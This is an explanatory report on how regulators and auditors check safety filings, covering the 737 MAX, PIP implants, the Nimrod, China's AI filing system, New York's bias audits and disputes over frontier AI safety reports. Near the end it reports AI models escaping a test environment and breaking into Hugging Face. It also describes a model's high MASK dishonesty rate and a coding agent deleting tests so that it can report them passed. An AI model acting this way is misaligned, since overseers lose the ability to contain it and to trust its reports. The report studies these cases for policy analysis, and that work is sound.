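FAA engineers relied on Boeing's assessment when they certified the 737 MAX. The agency's training specialists relied on Boeing's description of MCAS when they agreed to leave it out of pilots' manuals. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those specialists, although a jury acquitted the one who stood trial. Airlines and their pilots relied on the FAA. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

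A reviewer could have found the weak point by asking what one faulty sensor would do, then testing ordinary airline pilots in a simulator with all the alarms going off. This would not have required proving that anyone had lied. Instead, the evidence stayed with employees of the company seeking the certificate.

A regulator can review a hazard competently and still make a bad decision about it. After the first crash, the FAA did its own calculation and estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months later.

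### PIP breast implants

Under EU law, breast implants were too risky for self-declaration, so the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed a notified body and used TÜV Rheinland, a German one. PIP's design file described implants filled with an approved medical silicone gel. TÜV Rheinland reviewed the file and approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to put the CE marking on its implants.

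For years PIP instead filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made itself from industrial silicone. Patients relied on their surgeons, who relied on the CE marking. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

In a 2017 judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that TÜV Rheinland had made eight visits to PIP's factory between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. In that period it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the visitors, and the advance notice gave staff time to do so.

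A chemical test on one implant from the warehouse could have exposed the fraud. A check of the invoices could have too, because PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. French inspectors discovered the unapproved gel at the factory in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. A British expert group concluded in 2012 that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no sign that the gel was toxic.

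One patient argued that TÜV Rheinland should have made surprise visits, tested implants and read the invoices. The court held that EU law put no general duty on a notified body to do these things, although it had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. Under the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of the products.

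Everyone who trusted the CE marking on PIP's implant thought an outsider had checked the implant itself, rather than a description of an implant. The case suggests a fairly cheap precaution against a developer like Larch supplying a weaker copy of its model for testing. The auditor could open an ordinary customer account and repeat some of the tests on the version customers get.

### The Nimrod

It should be harder to make an inaccurate declaration in a safety case, because the author has to support every step of the argument. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but on 2 September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died.

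BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, did most of the work on the safety case between 2001 and 2004. A Ministry of Defence team then relied on the safety case to manage the fleet. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as the ministry's independent adviser. The arrangement appeared strong because it had an expert author, an informed customer and an outside check.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who examined what had gone wrong, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and the work became paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ supported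 the work without reading BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably escaped during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. An engineer could have seen beforehand, from the drawings or by opening a panel, that the duct ran through a compartment where fuel could collect. Nimrods had a long history of fuel leaks, and a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in 2004. Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have identified the risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

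Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argued in a 2011 paper that the format itself encourages this mistake, because engineers asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would instead ask them to find ways the system could hurt someone. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them short enough for people to read.

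The same habit could ruin a safety case for Larch's model. The people writing it would already know that earlier models had caused no biological disaster and that the launch was three weeks away. They might treat a weak test result as confirmation that the model was safe, whereas someone trying to prove it dangerous would have asked for better testers.

### Where regulators argue back

Nobody with power over the Nimrod safety case tried hard to prove it wrong. Defenders of safety cases say the method works when somebody does, and they can cite nuclear power as an example. A company that wants to build a new type of reactor in Britain can submit the design and its safety case to the nuclear regulator, whose own engineers spend several years looking for flaws in the argument.

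The French companies EDF and Areva did this with a reactor called the EPR. Reviewing the companies' document, the British regulator's engineers objected that the computers that ran the reactor in normal operation were not independent enough of the ones that protected it in an emergency, so a single fault might affect both. In 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators published a joint statement about the problem. In response, the companies added a backup safety system that doesn't use computers to the British design. The British regulator accepted the design in December 2012, before anyone had built an EPR in Britain.

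The evidence from offshore oil is more mixed. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Britain required operators to submit a safety case and get the regulator's acceptance before running a platform. British waters have had no disaster on that scale since, which is encouraging, but such disasters were already rare and the industry changed in many other ways after 1988. Between 2004 and 2007, the Health and Safety Executive, then the regulator, inspected nearly 100 offshore installations and found many with safety-critical equipment in poor condition, years after it had begun accepting their safety cases. Leveson complained in 2011 that hardly anyone had carefully compared safety cases with other methods, and success in two industries is no substitute for that comparison.

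Both regimes place the burden of persuasion on the company, as a licensing rule would for Larch, and both need a regulator with enough specialists to challenge the company's. They are also slow. The EPR assessment took about five years, while Dean Ball counted three or four months between new AI models. A regulator could save time by reviewing only what had changed since the last model, but someone would first have to establish that the rest of the old argument still applied.

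### How far a model resembles a kettle

When a laboratory fails a kettle, it can usually name the clause of the standard that the kettle didn't meet, and another laboratory can repeat the test. No such standard exists for Larch's claim that its model gives no material help with biological weapons. Larch decides what counts as "material", which tasks to use and how skilled the testers should be. This makes the claim harder to disprove, so a low rate of proven falsehoods among AI filings would be less reassuring than the same rate among declarations for kettles.

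The button batteries are probably the closest match to AI among the consumer goods. The laboratory could judge them only against a new, voluntary specification, and every battery failed it. The makers had not necessarily broken a promise, because the law didn't require them to meet that specification, but the packaging was still dangerous. An AI developer today can likewise file an accurate document and breach no binding standard, yet have a product that would fail a better test.

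A model is easier to check than a kettle in one respect. One good kettle doesn't guarantee that the next will be good, but every copy of a given model is the same, so a sound test of one covers them all, as long as the tested copy is the same as the one on sale. However, Larch can update its model overnight, which a manufacturer can't do to a kettle it has already sold. A model's behaviour also depends on what people ask it and which tools they connect to it, so testers may miss an ability because nobody tried the right approach.

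The makers also differ. Many of the worst results come from anonymous sellers of €10 gadgets, who can disappear when an inspector writes to them. The few companies that build frontier models are famous and have large legal departments and a great deal to lose, so it would be unfair to apply the failure rate of unbranded toys to them. Boeing is a better comparison because it was also famous and had a great deal to lose. It also had a century of experience and a regulator that had to approve its aircraft, but its safety assessment was still wrong about the most important assumption, how pilots would react.

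Checking that assumption would have required testing airline pilots in a simulator. A phone charger can be checked with a drop test and a voltmeter. To check Larch's biology claim, somebody has to recruit novices, design harmless tasks that are as hard as the real ones, get access to the right version of the model and spend months running the trial. Larch can then object, as it did to the university group, that the trial measured the wrong thing.

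## Do filings get reviewed? Algorithm registers and audit-posting laws

An agency that receives hundreds of filings a year can't run a trial like the university group's for each one. It could test every product briefly, read the documents, or store them and wait for complaints. China, New York City and several European governments have had registers or posting rules for AI long enough for researchers to see which option officials choose.

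### China's three procedures

China's rules apply to online services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", phrases the regulations don't define. In practice, the rules cover every AI service open to the public, including chatbots and image generators, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs three procedures for these services.

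The oldest is the algorithm filing, which began in March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms, such as the ones that choose a user's next video. A provider had to file within ten working days of starting the service, so the drafters probably intended the filing as a record rather than a permit. In January 2023 the CAC extended the duty to services that generate images, voices and other synthetic content.

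The generative AI filing is much more demanding, though the law hardly mentions it. Article 17 of the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires providers to carry out a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing under the 2022 rules. Officials then added a second procedure alongside the first. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," a Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several lawyers who had experience of the process.

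A lighter registration covers applications that call a model somebody else has filed. If Larch, through a Chinese company, offered its model to the public in China as a chatbot, it would probably need both filings. A travel app that sent its users' questions to Larch's filed model would only need to register, but if the app's maker retrained the model, it would probably need its own generative AI filing. Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a consultancy that helps foreign companies file, describes fine-tuning as a particularly important dividing line.

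The totals have grown quickly:

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |

The first row comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, the second from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the third from Sabio. All three rely on the CAC's figures. The list of algorithm filings is much longer. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025. Adding the lists would count many services twice, and the algorithm list also contains duplicates. Baidu, for instance, filed its ERNIE model once as a consumer service and once as technology for business customers. Some companies may also have filed for the money, because Shenzhen offers up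 to 1 million yuan for each algorithm a company registers.

### What goes into the file

A company filing an algorithm first proves its identity. It then submits a signed commitment, an account of how it handles its responsibility for algorithm security, a security self-assessment and a text for publication, according to the Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that the filing system's user manual also requires companies to name the datasets they trained on and state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information.

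The CAC provides seven templates for the self-assessment, one for each type of algorithm. In all of them, the company must explain how it reduces risks and protects users' rights. A company that recommends videos must also explain how it keeps content diverse, and one that dispatches delivery riders must evaluate the decisions its algorithm makes.

The public sees very little of this. The CAC released its first 30 filings in August 2022. According to the entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, the algorithm adds up the popularity of searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could more or less have guessed that. The CAC publishes the entries in batches as Word documents, so anyone who wants to search them must first compile them.

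A generative AI filing includes a fuller security assessment, along with the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The Guangzhou guide also asks for working test accounts, some with the company's extra moderation switched on and some without. A tester who compares the two can see how much of a model's good behaviour depends on that moderation. A company whose application only needs to be registered submits much the same package without the security assessment.

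Companies base the assessment on a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers training data, the model itself and the provider's security measures, and has an appendix on assessment methods. The standard is formally a recommended one, but Pi and colleagues call it a de facto benchmark for approval. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, translated the final text as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models so often.

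### Who reviews it, and for how long

According to the Guangzhou guide, a generative AI filing passes through two levels of government:

1. The company gets the form from the provincial CAC office, assesses its own model and sets up the test accounts.
2. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If either falls short, the office explains what is wrong, and the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
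3. The national CAC reviews the documents a second time and makes its own technical evaluation. If it is satisfied, it issues a filing number. If not, the company has to begin the filing again.

Practice may differ from this. Some of Bit Wise's sources said provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the offices just forwarded the documents. Some lawyers believed the CAC paid outside agencies to do the testing, but Bit Wise couldn't find out which agencies.

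No national deadline applies. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time there from four months to two (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). By then, 216 models had completed the process in the city. Even two months is at least half the usual gap between new frontier models. Providers must also report changes to the filed information within ten working days and reassess a model after a material update.

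### Record-keeping or a licence?

Two leading scholars disagreed about whether the Chinese system, often described as a register, works more like licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that, according to lawyers, many AI companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and didn't need a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that officials treated registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe and secure.

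They may have been looking at different procedures. Bit Wise's sources called the algorithm filing largely a formality, but said the generative AI filing involved several rounds of tests by the authorities. Pi and colleagues make the same distinction between a "procedural check" for algorithms and "substantive review" for large models. They worked mainly from official documents, and say they couldn't observe how officials verify a submission or whether there are enough staff to do it.

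People who had been through the review gave the Financial Times a more direct account in July 2024. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes the newspaper's report that the review was mandatory and that officials put batches of questions to each model. ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot were among the companies that took part. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said the tests took months of trial and error, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*.

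Sabio adds that filings often stall because the documents don't match the product. An official reads about a safety control, logs in with the test account and finds that the control is missing or doesn't work. Sabio's firm would gain from making the process sound difficult, but his account fits what the lawyers and the newspaper's sources said. The notified body for PIP's breast implants never compared the file with the product in this way.

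Rejections are harder to find, since the CAC publishes only the filings that succeed. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can adjust the model and try again. Some companies may keep doing this for a long time. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models and that about 45% had completed a filing. The other 55% were not all rejected. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 models and may never have meant to offer them to the public, so nobody outside the government can calculate a failure rate from these figures.

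A company still can't safely ignore the procedure. Some app stores ask for an algorithm registration number before they list an app, and a provider without one risks a takedown, a fine or, in extreme cases, criminal charges. The CAC made missing model filings one target of a nationwide campaign in 2026. In the campaign's first phase, officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin. The campaign also covered problems such as poor labelling and weak content filters, so the total doesn't show how many products lacked filings.

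### What the testers look for

The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed all expected content to be the main concern, and the Financial Times' sources said many of the test questions were about politically sensitive subjects. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* says the draft standard deals with some cybersecurity problems but mostly with output the Communist Party finds objectionable, including criticism of the Party's monopoly on power, as well as pornography, bullying and defamation. Dataconomy reports that under the CAC's guidelines a model may reject no more than 5% of questions in safety tests, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

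According to Sabio, the assessment covers not just politics but also discrimination, personal data, invented facts, and prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. The final standard has more detail than the draft on keeping personal information and copyrighted work out of training data.

None of this would do much to test Larch's claim about biological weapons. That claim needs a trial with novices, whereas a tester can ask a chatbot about a banned book and judge the reply in seconds, without knowing how the model works. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that China's rules on assessment before release, monitoring and rapid response could be extended to more severe, system-level threats. The CAC would need different expertise for that. Sheehan and Du cite a report of an early meeting at which ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors and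 simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials.

Volume is also a problem. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering thorough reviews only for high-risk models. By the end of that year, officials had approved 302 generative AI services. They approved another 446 in 2025 and 240 in the first half of 2026, so unless the CAC has added many more testers, each model now gets less of their time.

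### If a filed model causes harm

A filing number lets a provider keep its service online but doesn't protect it from liability. The Interim Measures hold providers responsible for generated content as its producers, and they contain no presumption that a filed service is safe or that its documents are true. After filing, a provider must still monitor what its model generates, remove unlawful content and report serious incidents.

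In January 2026, Merits & Tree listed what it called China's first lawsuit over an AI "hallucination", a false statement invented by a model. The user had received wrong information about a university. To decide whether the provider was at fault, the Hangzhou Internet Court considered its warnings to users and its efforts to make answers more reliable, then dismissed the claim. In a similar case, Larch could offer its completed filing as evidence that it had been careful, and the injured person could reply that the testers had never checked for the kind of harm that occurred.

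### New York City's posted bias audits

New York City relies on publication instead of approval. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates. If a Manhattan bank uses Alder's job screener, the law places these duties on the bank, not on Alder.

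The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the bank, and the screener passes 50 men and 40 women. The women's impact ratio is their 40% pass rate divided by the men's 50%, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the bank could post a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, but anyone suing it under other laws could use that ratio as evidence.

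In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell students check whether 391 employers had posted audit reports and notices to candidates. The students searched in October and November 2023 as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, without submitting applications. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

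The study does not conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two banks could therefore buy the same screener and only one would need an audit, because the other tells its recruiters to give interviews equal weight. Each bank decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool, and doesn't have to tell the city what it decided.

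A missing audit may mean that the employer has no such tool, thinks the law doesn't apply, has hidden the report deep in its website or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell these cases apart. When Consumer Reports emailed employers to check the results, 26 replied and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Alder has a similar choice in the EU, where it can declare its screener exempt from the high-risk rules, but it would still have to add an entry to a database.

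The audits that employers post look good, with only nine of the study's 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students started looking. This evidence is consistent with employers hiding bad results, though it doesn't prove that they do.

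Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. The work took hundreds of hours, partly because the city has no central collection. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the evidence of what the tool had done a year earlier.

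Gerchick and colleagues also found that missing data could conceal a failure. Suppose Alder's auditor knows the sex of 200 applicants and finds that the screener passed 50 of 100 men and 44 of 100 women, a comfortable ratio of 0.88. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and ten of them passed. If all 50 were women, the women's rate would fall to 54 out of 150, or 36%, and the ratio to 0.72. The posted figure could therefore mislead readers about the tool even if the auditor calculated it correctly.

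### One problem or seventeen

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 and can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. It mostly waited for complaints and, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), received two in two years.

Some complaints may never have reached the department, so the low count doesn't show that employers were behaving well. For an audit published in December 2025, staff of the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, made 12 test calls to 311, the city's hotline, to complain about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. With so few calls the percentage is rough, but the test shows that some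 complaints weren't passed on. Rejected applicants may also never learn that software scored their applications.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, using names from lists compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. It found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32 companies. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The department had a workbook for investigations but didn't use it for these reviews. It could also get technical help from the city's technology office, but Cunningham and Witt (2026) say in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that it used this help too little.

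The figure of 17 out of 32 shouldn't be read as a failure rate, because the 17 were potential violations and one company may have had several. The companies had also all posted something, so they were probably more careful than those that posted nothing. But two public bodies looked at the same documents, and the one in charge of enforcement missed nearly everything the other noticed. An agency can therefore report that it has reviewed its filings when it has barely examined them.

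The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found, so its lack of evidence is only weak evidence that violations are rare. Wright and colleagues had thought the law didn't let the department investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that it does.

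### Public bodies that register their own tools

Government departments don't have to protect products from competitors, so their registers should be easier to keep complete. Since February 2024, the UK has required central government departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that affect the public. Each record describes the tool, its data, its risks and how people are involved in its decisions. A senior official in the department is accountable for the record's accuracy, but no outsider verifies it, and a department can keep using a tool without publishing a record.

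By 2025 the register held about 80 records, up from fewer than ten in 2022. Pi and colleagues examined one that Hampshire and Thames Valley Police had published while the scheme was still voluntary. It described a tool meant to help officers grade the risk of future domestic abuse, listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. Three years later the record contained no assessment and did not show that the police had put the tool on hold, which Pi and colleagues learned from an Amnesty International report. The record may well have been accurate when the police filed it, but nobody was responsible for noticing when it went out of date.

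In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems they were using or had used. Only 5% of these, about 22, were in the national algorithm register, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Some of these omissions were legitimate, since not every system had to be registered and 167 were still experimental. But even if all 22 registered systems were among the 266 non-experimental ones, more than nine in ten of those 266 were missing from the register.

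The Dutch register has since grown to over 1,300 algorithms from more than 500 organisations, according to the Dutch government (*How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success*, Digital Government, 2026). Nieuwenhuizen's *Algorithm Registers* (2025) found that public bodies disclose information selectively and that watchdogs and oversight authorities don't currently consider the registers useful. Nieuwenhuizen also thinks that having to write an entry may discipline officials and make them use algorithms more responsibly, a benefit that wouldn't depend on anyone reading the entry.

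### Who checks an entry before it counts

| System | Check before the entry takes effect | If nobody approves it |
|---|---|---|
| China, algorithm filing | Officials, mostly on procedure | No number, and a risk of takedown |
| China, generative AI filing | Provincial and national officials, on the documents and the working model | The service can't lawfully open to the public |
| China, registration of applications | Local officials, with no security assessment to read | No number, and a risk of takedown |
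| New York City, Local Law 144 | An auditor hired by the employer; no official | Approval isn't needed |
| UK algorithm records | A senior official in the organisation that uses the tool | Approval isn't needed |

Officials reliably look at the product only under China's generative AI filing, where the company can't launch until they have finished. A company that loses customers every week it waits has a strong reason to answer their questions and fix what they find. Nobody waits for the city's approval in New York, for an outside check in Britain, or for a review of Alder's entry in the EU database or the reports that developers publish under US state laws, so officials can put off reading those documents without delaying anything.

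The Chinese review has its own weakness, because the CAC does not disclose the test questions, the results or the failures. Outsiders cannot tell from the published list whether a provincial tester was careless or ran out of time. A hospital could also read too much into Larch's filing number, as it might with an Illinois audit, because the testers may never have asked about biological weapons.

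## How reliable are frontier AI developers' safety reports?

When no official has to read a developer's safety report before release, watchdog groups and newsletter writers are often the first to examine it closely. In 2025 and 2026 they accused xAI, OpenAI and Google of breaking their own safety rules when releasing models. They complained about missing results and about how the companies had interpreted their rules, but didn't accuse any of the three of inventing a test result.

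Larch's biology report could be unreliable in three ways. Larch could falsely state that novices got no further with the model when its own trial found that they did. It could omit the trial and publish only a multiple-choice score. Or it could report the trial accurately but interpret its own rules in whatever way allowed the release. For example, if its framework requires extra safeguards for a model that gives "material" help, and novices with the model completed 15% more of the practice tasks, Larch can decide that 15% isn't material. Many frameworks rely on similar words, such as "severe" or "acceptable", and the developer decides what they mean when it most wants to launch.

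SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made in good faith. An omission breaks the law only if the missing information was required or if leaving it out makes the rest misleading. It is harder to punish a developer for interpreting its own framework generously, because a court would first have to decide that the framework meant something else.

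The Midas Project, which has publicised all three cases, is an advocacy group that wants outsiders to set the standards for AI companies, so it has a reason to look for violations. Gallagher gives the group's account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, but the companies' own documents are better evidence where they exist.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of the two levels that trigger safeguards. This was the first OpenAI model to get that rating. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model deserved it, but gave the rating as a precaution because the model had passed every threshold in three sets of hacking tests.

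The dispute is about what a High rating in cybersecurity required. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table that lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. For that rating, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use by OpenAI's own staff. The worry is that a model good at hacking could get around the systems that monitor it. The safeguards column sets no other condition, but in the risk column OpenAI describes this danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

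OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate for a report on safeguards against the risks of internal use. But it argued that its framework didn't require such safeguards for this model. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the rule to apply to models with both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

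The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Its spokesperson said substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts supported its view of the model's autonomy.

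The critics have the stronger argument on the text, though not by as much as they suggest, because the risk column gives OpenAI a reasonable case that the safeguard was meant for a narrower danger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary from ten months before the dispute, interpreted a High cybersecurity rating as "probably" triggering misalignment safeguards. Its author had no release to attack or defend at the time.

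A second table in the framework weakens OpenAI's case. In the row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI promised a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model had High capabilities in any of the main risk categories. The literal wording covers GPT-5.3-Codex twice, because OpenAI also treated the model as High in biology. OpenAI could argue that the row applies only to models that are already autonomous.

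OpenAI's evidence on autonomy was thin as well. It admitted in the card that it had no robust tests for this ability and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands. The card also includes a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. That result ought to make a company less sure, even though looking for software bugs for tens of hours isn't the same as running a whole attack unaided.

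OpenAI handled two similar doubts in opposite ways. It assumed that the model was capable of dangerous hacking but lacked autonomy, though it could prove neither. It in effect left its critics to make the case that the model had autonomy, even though OpenAI had the model, the logs and the staff.

In a contract dispute, a court may read an unclear clause against the party that wrote it. SB 53 contains no such rule for safety frameworks, so a vague framework may later be read in the developer's favor.

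The dispute resumed in July 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI clearly had an autonomous model. The attack shows that the danger in the framework's risk column was real within six months, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards, because it involved later models.

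### Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models spend much more computing time on a problem. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. Gallagher compares this with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the ordinary model. The earlier preview of Deep Think scored 45.1%, according to *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*. That is the fairer comparison, though the score still nearly doubled.

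Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by Gallagher, promised new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The puzzles don't measure anything dangerous, but the coding results are more relevant to cybersecurity. Deep Think's rating on a competitive programming benchmark was 3,455, against 2,512 for Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*. The two were almost level on a test that combines images and text, so Google could point to some abilities that had hardly changed, but it would struggle to call the change in coding immaterial.

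When the Midas Project asked Google for the new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google said it had "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch". It later corrected its first statement, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Google still said the improvement hadn't triggered its framework's requirements, but promised to share the extra safety tests.

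A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model since the update, and that the public had therefore used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous model. The timing is consistent with this inference but doesn't prove it.

Reusing an older evaluation can be sensible. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* also cites the company's frontier safety assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. Flash is smaller and cheaper than Pro, so if Pro can't do something dangerous, Flash probably can't either. For Deep Think, however, the company used an evaluation of a weaker system to draw conclusions about a stronger one. That works only if the weaker system was far below the danger level, and readers would need to see the margin to check this.

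If Google did run the extra tests before launch, its main fault was leaving them out of its report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* covers the system's performance in maths, code, physics and chemistry, but readers had only a spokesperson's word that it was safe to launch.

### xAI's Grok Code Fast 1

xAI made a much more precise promise. The risk management framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August used MASK, a benchmark for honesty. MASK establishes what a model treats as true by asking neutrally, then puts it under pressure to assert the opposite, and counts how often it does. xAI's condition for deploying a system was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes it.

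xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated six days later. It gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

xAI released the model anyway and gave two reasons in the card, which a version of the same commentary reproduces. The model had weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4, meaning abilities that serve both good and harmful ends, so it presented a low risk overall. And since xAI intended it for coding and didn't expect wide use as a general assistant, the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns".

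The second reason amounts to an exception for coding models, but the quoted threshold contains no such exception. The Midas Project also thinks the exception is backwards, because a coding agent acts on a computer with less supervision than a chatbot gets. For example, a coding agent might report that its program passed every test when it had deleted the tests.

According to Drew in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, another watchdog, AI Lab Watch, spotted the mismatch first. AI Lab Watch had already criticised the threshold, arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If that is right, missing the target is little evidence that Grok Code Fast 1 was dangerous. The miss is still substantial evidence that the framework was weak, because it didn't hold back the first new model after its publication.

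xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it must be the dishonesty rate, since the limit applies to dishonesty.

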